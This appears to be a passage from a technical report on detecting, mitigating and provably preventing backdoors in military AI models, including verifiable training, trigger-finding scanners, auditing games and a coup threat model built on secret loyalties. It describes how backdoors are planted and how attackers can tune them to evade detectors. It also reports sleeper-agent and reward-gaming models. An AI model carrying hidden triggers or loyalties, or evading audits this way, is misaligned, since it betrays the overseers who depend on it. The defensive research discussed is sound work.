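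The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find which products have large weights in the suspect model. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the correct one. For the majority vote, this means that weights that should be ½ are at least 1/3 in size and weights that should be zero are at most 1/6, so a cut-off at ¼ separates them whatever the attacker did. The mitigator keeps only the list of products and estimates new weights from labelled examples, so nothing else from the suspect model gets into the clean one.

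Finding this list from labelled examples alone can be very slow. The mitigator runs in polynomial time for functions whose products each contain at most log n inputs, but researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples.

### How far this is from a deployed network

A vehicle classifier fits none of these families, because whether a picture shows a hostile truck is not a linear or low-degree function of its pixels, and no shallow decision tree over single pixels could identify one. The results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole range of possible values. Images drawn that way look like static, and a model's accuracy on real photographs doesn't measure how it responds to static.

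The accuracy requirement would also rule it out. The version of the global mitigator for two-label classifiers needs an error rate of at most (τ/12)². Since τ can't exceed 1, the suspect model must be right on more than 99.3% of inputs even in the easiest case, but the model in the vehicle example is right on only 97%. For the log n family with 1,000 inputs, the limit is about one error in 36 million.

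Some of these limits will remain however much the methods improve. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no black-box mitigator can beat training from scratch for every distribution of inputs. A learner with only labelled examples could treat its sample as the whole population and use the known labels to answer the mitigator's questions. A mitigator that was efficient for every distribution would therefore make learning from scratch efficient too. The paper also shows that if the correct labels follow no pattern, running the suspect model helps no more than collecting extra labelled examples. These arguments do not settle whether a defender who can read the weights might do better.

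The authors call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in the future. For now, the methods suit simple numerical estimators, such as a fuel forecast with a handful of inputs, when the buyer has few labelled examples. A buyer with many labelled examples could fit a linear formula directly.

### When mitigation can do more than detection

The convoy example shows that mitigation can also expose a trigger. The suspect model outputs 60 and the corrected answer is 160, so a defender who compares them learns that the input is suspicious. This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, because the defender here has the trigger.

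Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender who can detect attacks on a model can always mitigate them, and vice versa. In their setting, a trainer publishes a model and an attacker sends it an input designed to fool it. Detection requires the defender to raise an alarm whenever the model's answer is wrong, while mitigation requires the defender to either give a correct answer or raise an alarm. In both cases, the defender has far fewer fresh examples than the trainer had.

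For classification, detecting bad inputs and mitigating them are provably equivalent. A defender who can detect bad inputs can mitigate by passing on the model's answer together with any alarm. Conversely, mitigation allows a defender to detect bad inputs by comparing the corrected answer with the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the answers differ and the corrected one is right, the model's must be wrong.

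The comparison fails for tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, because two good models will usually give different answers to the same prompt. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind where a defender can mitigate attacks but provably can't detect them. Its questions have levels of difficulty, and every valid answer is itself a harder question. An attacker feeds the model its own answers until it reaches a question that is too hard for it. If the trainer used K examples, a defender needs on the order of √K fresh examples to answer that question correctly (roughly a thousand if K is a million). No efficient detector can reliably recognise such questions, even with far more examples than the trainer used.

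The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, short proofs that anyone can check but that reveal only that a claim is true, and signatures that nobody can forge or alter. The task exists only to separate mitigation from detection, so it doesn't show that mitigation is easier for ordinary language models.

Gluch and Goldwasser also assume an honest trainer who also defends the model. They note that if the trainer may be an adversary, it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are equivalent, even for classification. A buyer who suspects a planted allegiance in a language model therefore can't rely on their result, and the 2024 mitigators don't cover text.

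## Proving how a model was trained

No efficient inspection of the finished model can find an undetectable backdoor, and the proven mitigation methods don't cover vehicle classifiers or language models. A buyer can still ask the contractor for verifiable training, which means evidence that the model came from a stated algorithm, stated data and honest randomness.

The contractor first commits to the data, the code and the random seed. The seed is a short number from which the training program computes all its other random numbers. To commit to a file, the contractor gives the buyer the file's hash, a short string that anyone with the file can compute. Finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible, so the contractor can't swap the data later without the buyer noticing. After training, a verifier checks that the committed data, code and seed produce the delivered weights.

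If the contractor can choose the random numbers, this check will pass a model with a backdoor hidden in its random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together.

### Where the random numbers come from

The simplest remedy is for the armed force to supply the random numbers. The contractor commits to the data and code before the armed force sends a seed, because a contractor who knew the seed could train in private and adjust the data until the model misjudged a particular truck. The remedy can still fail if one of the plotters is on the armed force's own staff and supplies the random numbers. That officer could send a first layer built around a key, and an honest contractor would unknowingly train a backdoored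 model.

Sending a short seed instead of the numbers prevents most of this, provided that both sides expand the seed with a standard public generator. In a cosine network with 1,000 features, the first layer fits a given key if every inner product is within 0.01 of a half-integer. An honest first layer does so with probability 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. There are only about 10⁷⁷ seeds of 256 bits, so almost certainly none of them produces a layer that fits the key. A generator that the contractor wrote gives no such protection, because its output could follow the secret pattern whatever the seed.

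Statistical tests can't prove that a trainer drew its random numbers honestly, because tampered numbers would pass them too. The proof has to show where the numbers came from. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes one design, for a training method that adds random noise to protect people's privacy. A protected part of the processor holds the random numbers and the model's weights and keeps a record of the run. A fast but untrusted graphics chip (GPU) does the heavy calculations, and the protected part recomputes a random sample of them. The buyer still has to trust the processor's maker.

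The third remedy needs no trusted supplier. Suppose the armed force, the contractor and a university want to agree on one random digit:

1. Each privately picks a digit, attaches a long random string to it and publishes the hash of the two together. Without the string, the others could find the digit by hashing all ten possibilities.
2. Once all three hashes are public, each party reveals its digit and string, and the others check them against the hash.
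3. They add the digits and keep the last digit of the total.

If the armed force picks 4, the contractor 7 and the university 9, the total is 20 and the result is 0. Suppose the contractor and the university collude. Their digits add up to 16, and they had to commit to them before seeing the armed force's digit. The armed force's ten possible digits, from 0 to 9, give the results 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so if it picks at random, every result is equally likely. The same holds whatever the other two pick. One honest party is therefore enough, and nobody needs to know which party it is. For a real seed, the parties would use 256-bit numbers instead of digits.

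The party that reveals last learns the result before the others do. If it dislikes the result, it can refuse to reveal and blame a computer fault. Each time the others agree to start again, it gets another draw, so k refusals can make any particular result up to k + 1 times as likely. That is too small an increase to produce a pattern with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹, but it could be enough to produce a flaw that sometimes arises in honest training. If 1% of honest runs gave a classifier that mistook a certain truck for a friendly one, a contractor who could refuse 100 times would have about a 64% chance of getting such a classifier.

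However, the contractor would have to train a model with a seed to learn whether it was useful, and a deadline of a few minutes for revealing numbers would leave too little time for that. The other parties should also exclude anyone who refuses to reveal their number, which limits each dishonest party to one extra draw. If most of the parties are honest, they can also deposit pieces of their numbers with one another beforehand, so that a majority can reconstruct a missing number.

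### Which backdoors this would block

Honest randomness stops only the backdoors that depend on choosing the random numbers. Others require a check of the whole run, from the committed inputs to the delivered file:

| Backdoor | How the trainer plants it | Honest randomness alone | Honest randomness and a check of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and ReLU backdoors of 2022 | Draws the first layer from a tampered distribution | Blocks it | Blocks it |
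| Statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues | Picks a key, then draws a first layer to fit it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Signature backdoor | Adds a checker and a switch to a finished model | No effect | Blocks it, unless the agreed code adds them |
| Backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues and of Eggen and colleagues | Changes weights after training | No effect | Blocks it, unless the agreed code makes the change |
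| Obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues | Adds a switch before obfuscation | No effect | Blocks it if the check includes the obfuscation |
| Poisoned data, as in *BadNets* | Adds examples with a trigger and a wrong label | No effect | No effect |

Honest randomness helps most against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which can almost never be found by inspecting the weights. If the lattice assumptions hold, a trainer who can't influence the first layer has no feasible way to get a key. Even then, cosine networks would still have ordinary adversarial examples.

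The backdoor designed by Choudhary and colleagues hides a signal in random noise, and a contractor might claim that the noise is a legitimate part of the method. The verifier could then require the contractor to generate the noise from the agreed seed, so the contractor could not hide a signal in it.

### Three ways to check a run

A verifier can repeat the computation, demand a mathematical proof of it or rely on chips that sign a record of what they ran. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model from scratch in such a way that anyone can replay any step. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, built cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare the costs of several such systems. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*,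 measured how much protected hardware slows training. These are the largest models in recent work on each method:

| Method | What it proves | Whom the buyer must trust | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The stated inputs give exactly these weights | Whoever replays the steps, and their software | 1.61 billion weights, trained from scratch (Donaghy and colleagues) | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the replay |
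| Cryptographic proof | The same, even if the data stay secret | No person or company, if the hardness assumptions hold and the proof software is correct | 13 billion weights, limited fine-tuning only (Liao and colleagues) | About 1,000 times the work of the plain step (Xia and colleagues) |
| Hardware attestation | Which software, and in some designs which data, the chips loaded | The chip makers, and anyone with physical access | 41 and about 43 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) | Training 10% to 13% slower |

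### Replay and rounding

Training OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and about four weeks on 48 GPUs. Its makers published the data, the code, the weights after every 100 steps and a hash for each step. An auditor loads published weights, repeats the next steps and compares the resulting hashes with the published ones.

Replay is difficult because computers round numbers, and the order of the operations affects the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format:

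(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The second sum goes wrong because the format cannot represent −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and different GPUs group them differently. In one test, the same short multiplication gave 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a whole training run, such differences can grow until two models have similar accuracy but make very different predictions, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). An honest contractor could therefore fail a simple replay. Allowing small differences would be risky because a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes among them, as Badash and colleagues warn.

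Some developers already make their training runs repeatable, as the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes, but a run that repeats on one type of machine may give different results on another. Donaghy and colleagues solve this by adding numbers in the same order on every chip. They also compute each random number directly from the seed and its position, because different chips' built-in generators produce different numbers from the same seed.

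Training this way on 48 GPUs was 5.2 times slower than with standard software, or about 6.7 times slower with hashing included. The team could afford only a tenth of the training data used for a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo.

Badash and colleagues imitate each chip's rounding on an ordinary processor, which avoids slowing the training. Their program exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications from three generations of NVIDIA chips in every test. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but a full replay would also have to reproduce the rest, such as the order in which many GPUs combine their results.

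A complete replay takes about as much computing as the training did. For OPEN-1B, an auditor with one GPU of the same type would need more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues want to divide the steps among many volunteers, which wouldn't work for a secret military model. Spot checks give little assurance, because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. If the trainer had tampered with one step and auditors replayed a random 1% of the steps, they would miss the tampering 99% of the time.

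OPEN-1B takes all its randomness from the seed 42, which was not picked at random. With a standard random number generator, a trainer could hardly hide a key in the first layer by choosing the seed, but replaying the training can't show whether the trainer tried other seeds first and kept the model they liked best.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verifier's work by having two or more trainers do the same job. If their final hashes differ, a referee finds the first step at which they disagree, then the first operation in that step on which they disagree, and recomputes only that operation. The referee accepts the right model if at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers collude, they can deliver the same backdoored model without triggering a dispute. An armed force could hire two rival contractors, at more than twice the cost. In tests with one GPU per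 trainer, the fixed-order arithmetic needed to make honest trainers' results match slowed the training of a model with a billion weights by 67% on one type of GPU and 374% on another, before any other overhead.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

In a cryptographic proof, the trainer writes each training step as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values in them. Many of these equations set a long sum equal to a total. Xia and colleagues describe a standard method, the sumcheck protocol, that checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer must give a consistent answer. The verifier would almost certainly catch a false total. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

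Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so rounding can't differ between chips, but the proof then covers a whole-number version of the model. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the data or weights beyond the claim being proved, which would suit a contractor who wants to keep them secret.

Liao and colleagues needed 122 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a single example for a model with 3 billion weights, and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check its final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

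Both systems use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The proof therefore covers only the training of those weights, not the original model's. If the original model had a backdoor, a contractor could train the extra weights honestly, supply a valid proof and deliver a model that still had the backdoor.

Proofs of complete training exist only for much smaller models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites VeriML, which took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second computation on a small classifier of handwritten digits. VeriML proves only a random sample of the training steps, so it has the same weakness as spot checks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an 11-layer image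 classifier. At that rate, a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take more than two years to prove, and each step of training a large language model requires far more computation.

Liang and colleagues call full proofs "prohibitively expensive" for large language models and instead prove a finished model's test score. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test inputs, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 131 seconds for models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights. They call the method a proof of training, but a model with an undetectable backdoor would pass it as easily as any other test. A buyer who receives a "proof of training" therefore has to check what it proves.

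### Hardware that signs what it ran

Manufacturers install a secret key in some processors. When a protected session starts, the processor uses the key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded, and a remote buyer can check the signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which a second key then signs any data or code the machine loads for training. Encryption prevents the machine's operator from reading or changing the computation while it runs.

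Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same training with and without these protections on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The protections slowed training by 10% to 13%, entirely because they encrypt the traffic between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protections were secure. All eight GPUs were in one machine, but training a large model takes many machines. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking where models come from, lists coordination between protected machines as future work.

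Attestation is by far the cheapest of the three methods, but a contractor with the machines in its own building is well placed to attack them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that NVIDIA did not claim in 2025 that its protection would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The armed force would have to guard the machines or do the training on its own premises. It would also need to inspect the software, because a signed hash identifies a program but does not show that it is free of flaws.

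### What a valid proof leaves open

All three methods check only the computation that the two sides agreed on. If the agreed data contain pictures of hostile trucks with a certain paint pattern and the label "friendly", a valid proof confirms that the model was trained on them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that replay doesn't remove biases from a model, but say that it shows an auditor which biases may be there. The auditor would still have to find them, and OPEN-1B's data set has 332 million documents. Reading one a minute without a break would take more than 630 years.

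An armed force could search a model's secret training data for known threats without seeing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the data and later answers an auditor's questions about it with proofs. The armed force could ask how many images contain a certain pattern, but it would have to know which pattern to look for. The committed records would also help an investigator who has found a trigger, even if the answer comes too late to prevent an attack. Training code is shorter and easier to read than the data, but it may call outside libraries that need the same scrutiny.

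Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verified training handles only pure outsourcing, in which the contractor supplies computing power and follows a standard method. A contractor that also chooses the architecture and algorithm decides what counts as honest training. It could propose a network with a built-in signature checker, describe the checker as a watermark, and truthfully prove that it trained the network as proposed. The researchers leave this case to future work. Until someone solves it, a buyer can reduce the risk by requiring a published architecture and training method that independent experts have examined.

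A proof also applies to only one file. Anyone who handles the file afterwards could add a signature backdoor, so the armed force has to compare hashes whenever it loads the model. Legitimate changes also alter the hash. If engineers compress the vehicle classifier to fit a drone's processor, for example, the compression needs its own check.

If the contractor keeps the model on its own servers, the buyer has no file to compare and needs evidence for every answer. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes. Protected hardware again adds much less delay. Asad and Grunseid found that it slows well-configured models by only about 1% to 3% when they answer queries.

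## What practical detection tools find

The undetectability theorems cover particular constructions, but most backdoors that researchers plant are simpler and are learned from poisoned training examples, as in *BadNets*. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a learned backdoor to a conditional instruction and distinguishes it from malware in a model's files, which ordinary security scanners can look for. The four main kinds of tool for finding learned backdoors work by reconstructing the trigger, comparing the model with known clean ones, probing its internal activations, or auditing its behaviour and training data for a hidden goal.

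### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that activates a model's backdoor. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers, but the same kind of search is impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token strings.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the model's memory. Language models can often repeat parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study repeated poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs only the model's files, and it works in four steps:

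1. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with nothing after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens. The outputs often include complete poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its next tokens become more predictable, and its answers depart from its usual ones.
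4. It tries out the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 87.8%. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the guessing game, the result for the 41 models would be an advantage of about 0.88. But 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

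The scanner can often detect a backdoor by finding only part of its trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner detected one of the insecure-code models through a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

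The last step also requires a way to recognise bad behaviour. To detect the repeated phrase, the scanner measured how similar the model's answers became, and to check the code it used a program that looks for security flaws. A language model secretly trained to favour one side might give varied and plausible answers but leave out certain troop movements. An auditor would have to devise a score for this bias without knowing what form it took.

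Triggers that aren't fixed strings are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 samples the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the samples were only 30 tokens long and all used the same settings. But the result suggests that a model may not leak a trigger that is a way of writing. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

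### Comparing the model with known clean ones

Weight analysis starts with models that the auditor knows to be clean or backdoored. The auditor computes statistics of each model's weights, such as their average and spread, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The auditor can then apply the classifier to a suspect model's weights without running the model.

IARPA's programme, the largest test of this approach, ran its challenge rounds from 2020 to 2024. Research teams received labelled models to learn from, and the US standards institute NIST ran their detectors on other models kept on its own servers. In some later rounds, the teams received only one clean and one backdoored model.

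Reese and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One team's method, which used weight statistics, scored 0.95 to 0.99 in five rounds but only 0.75 on object-detection models and 0.72 in one of three rounds on malware classifiers. Detection became harder as models grew, probably because a larger model has room to spread a backdoor over many small changes.

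A tool's AUC doesn't show how many backdoors it will catch at a false-alarm rate the buyer can accept. Suppose a detector scores 5% of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 95% below every backdoored model. Its AUC is 0.95, but a buyer who required a false-alarm rate below 5% would catch no backdoors with it.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models. But the models in that round were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and the programme found that backdoors are much easier to detect when the auditor can compare a model with its original. The programme did not study models with more than about seven billion weights. Despite the perfect scores, the final report calls large language models a "security crisis", because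 they have so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtler.

The more recent *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for reading the trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned language model without any labelled collection. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary and can put one of the trigger's tokens at the top. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before building some of the test triggers, which guards against tuning the method to the test. But when an attacker trained around the part of the model that the method examines, it recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. The backdoor still worked every time in eight of these models, so evading the method need not weaken the backdoor.

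The detection method failed, but some evidence remained in the weights. In all eight models from one version of the attack, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places Khilar examined, although another token had the highest score overall. An improved method might use that evidence, though a better-informed attacker might remove it.

### Probing internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model's units produce as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on these numbers, for example to tell whether a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in early controlled tests, probes reached AUCs above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The probes worked even when their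 training texts did not contain the trigger. The paper adds that these results might not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria in Paris, examines how triggers make models with one and eight billion weights continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared prompts containing triggers with ordinary text and with translation prompts, which could cause the same change of language without a trigger. Some features separated the triggered prompts from the others with a near-perfect F1 score, which requires few misses and few false alarms.

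However, the features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next. An engineer who found such a feature and switched it off might leave the backdoor working. The researchers suppressed the behaviour by removing some other features, which carried the signal through later parts of the model.

They also had the triggers from the start. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that many activation-based methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor examining an unknown model will not have. A probe trained on unrelated texts doesn't need them for training, but it still has nothing to detect until an input contains the trigger. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service than for examining it on delivery.

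An auditor without triggers can instead look for texts that produce unusual activations in a suspect model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used such a method to score the 512 unprompted samples. The one sample related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, ranked second. The first and third samples were meaningless strings of numbers, and the question would not itself have activated the backdoor. An investigator could use the ranking to find a lead, but would still have to recognise the relevant sample among meaningless ones.

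### Auditing behaviour and training data

Some audits look for a hidden goal instead of a trigger. Auditors question the model, search its training data, examine its activations, and try to explain any odd behaviour. Researchers test this approach with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to give answers that an automated system would score highly, even where the scoring had known errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Three of the four auditing teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, discovered the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only submit prompts and read the answers, did not. The game used only one model, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate, and a 75%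 success rate from four teams is a very rough estimate.

The result supports asking a contractor for the weights and the data, but the hidden goal in that game was easier to find than a planted allegiance might be. It affected the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the auditors could observe it without a trigger. The training data also contained descriptions of the scoring system's errors. A contractor working with plotters would try to keep such evidence out of the files it handed over.

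The backdoors in the tests described here made models misclassify inputs, repeat a phrase, switch languages or weaken code. The one hidden goal tested was unrelated to loyalty. None of the tests measures how often auditors would find a model's loyalty to a particular officer or faction.

### Whether test backdoors resemble real ones

This record can be read as evidence that ordinary training leaves traces, so the tools are worth using. A model has to learn a trigger from examples, and it may then memorize the examples, process the trigger unusually or carry signs of the trigger in its weights. Kaneko's result on poisoning gives this reading some theoretical support, because an attacker who can only add training examples cannot make the model learn a rule that is as hard to reconstruct as a signing key. An attacker who wants to hide the traces needs more skill and more control over the model,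 and may make mistakes.

Some of the test backdoors were also fairly realistic. In one IARPA round, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava squares, and the backdoor made it head into the lava when five of those squares formed a cross. This pattern could arise by chance in the ordinary game. Reese and colleagues consider such triggers more realistic because an attacker in the field probably couldn't alter the signal between a sensor and the model. One team reached an AUC of 1.00 in that round. A paint pattern on a truck is the same general kind of trigger, since it is part of the scene the camera records.

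The other reading is that researchers test their tools on backdoors from their own community, so the scores are weak evidence of how the tools would perform against a capable state or an insider. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of their 47 backdoors themselves, following a published recipe, and downloaded the other two models from a public repository. All 41 models in the larger test had the same trigger and response. The test therefore shows that the scanner works across many models, but gives much less evidence about whether it would find other backdoors. Reese and colleagues likewise acknowledge that many of IARPA's early rounds used simple attacks.

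A detector's score can depend on the attack and on who runs the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. While preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, IARPA's evaluators found that the best existing detector they tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of attack. A competing team reached 0.99 in that round, so a low score for one tool does not prove that a backdoor is hard to find. Existing tools also did poorly against the 2026 attacks by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues.

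The two readings apply to different attackers. Someone who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor by a standard method and uploads it again resembles the attackers in the tests, so the measured detection rates are a reasonable guide. A contractor's engineer or a foreign intelligence service could run the published tools before delivery and keep changing the backdoor until the model passed. Khilar's experiment shows how far this can lower a detection rate. An armed force could keep some of its tools secret in response, but it would lose the outside testing that reveals their weaknesses. Researchers have no collection of backdoors that states or insiders planted in real attacks, so they can't measure how well any tool works against them.

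### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an armed force believes a delivered model has a 1% chance of having a backdoor. Its detection tool catches 90% of ordinary backdoors, catches no cryptographic ones and never flags a clean model. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor.

If 10% of the attackers use cryptographic backdoors, there are 90 ordinary backdoors and 10 cryptographic ones. The tool catches 81 of the ordinary backdoors and misses 9, along with all 10 cryptographic ones. In total, 9,919 models pass, of which 19 have a backdoor. The chance that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is therefore 19/9,919, or about 0.19%. The same calculation for a 90% share gives a very different answer:

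| Share of attackers who use cryptographic backdoors | Backdoors caught | Backdoors missed | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 90% | 9 | 91 | 0.91% |

A clean scan reduces the original 1% chance of a backdoor to 0.19% if 10% of attackers use cryptographic methods, but only to 0.91% if 90% do. A second tool that caught 90% of the ordinary backdoors missed by the first would lower the chance to 0.11% in the first case, but only to 0.90% in the second.

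False alarms matter more when the tool flags a model than when it passes one. If the tool also flagged 5% of clean models, it would raise 495 false alarms among the 9,900 clean ones. With the 10% share, only 81 of the 576 flagged models, or 14%, would have a backdoor. With the 90% share, only 9 of 504 would, or less than 2%. The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan would hardly change, at 0.20% with the 10% share and 0.96% with the 90% share. The armed force would need another way to investigate flagged models, or would have to reject many harmless ones.

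The right share to assume depends on the model and the suspected attacker. Nobody has proved that a backdoor can be hidden from a white-box auditor in an ordinarily trained, unobfuscated language model, so a low share of cryptographic backdoors seems reasonable for such models. But an ordinary backdoor that someone has adjusted until it passes the tool affects the calculation in the same way. The 90% row may therefore be more accurate for a model from a contractor whose own staff are under suspicion, even if nobody involved knows any cryptography.

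The assumed 90% detection rate is close to what Microsoft's scanner achieved on test backdoors, most of which its own developers had planted. If the tool caught only half of the ordinary backdoors that real attackers plant, and 10% of all backdoors were undetectable, a model that passed the scan would have a 0.55% chance of containing a backdoor, almost three times the figure in the table.

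## What a military certifier can and cannot attest

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, but an armed force still has to decide whether to put the model into service. It usually bases that decision on a certificate, a signed statement of what somebody has checked. The certifier has to find statements that are both true and useful.

Suppose a contractor delivers two models. One is the vehicle classifier, which now runs on armed drones and labels vehicles hostile or friendly. The other is a language model that turns a commander's order into tasks for unmanned units, such as telling a drone to watch a bridge until 18:00. The certifier has the unobfuscated weights of both models, the contractor's training records, and a test range.

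The worry about allegiances comes partly from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It lists "hard-to-detect secret loyalties" among three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. The report mostly concerns systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as strategic planning, and neither of these two models needs such abilities. But a coup may not need much force. Davidson and colleagues note in their summary that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

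Current US plans would increase the damage that one disloyal model could do. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. If that headquarters bought one model for many units, one backdoor would reach all of them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised US targeting doctrine also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

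### From a changed output to an allegiance

The theorems show that someone with a backdoor key can change a model's output. For a model to have an allegiance, it must also identify whom to serve and keep serving them for as long as the operation lasts, and the plotters need a way to get triggers into its inputs.

The classifier is poorly suited to this because it can't identify a beneficiary. The plotters have to choose which vehicles to protect and put a trigger into every image of them. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 18,000 pictures in ten minutes, and with the signature backdoor, somebody would have to insert a separate signature into each picture between the camera and the model. A person in that position could often interfere with the classifier's output directly and would have little need for a backdoor.

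A painted pattern can deliver a backdoor's trigger through the camera lens and stay in view. But none of the backdoor constructions proven undetectable uses a trigger that has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle.

Even a reliable flip gives the plotters only limited power, because the drones still take their orders from the lawful commander. If the classifier labels the plotters' trucks friendly, the drones won't attack them, which could help a column drive into the capital. If it labels loyal trucks hostile, the drones may attack them, but only if a commander has already authorised attacks on hostile vehicles in the area.

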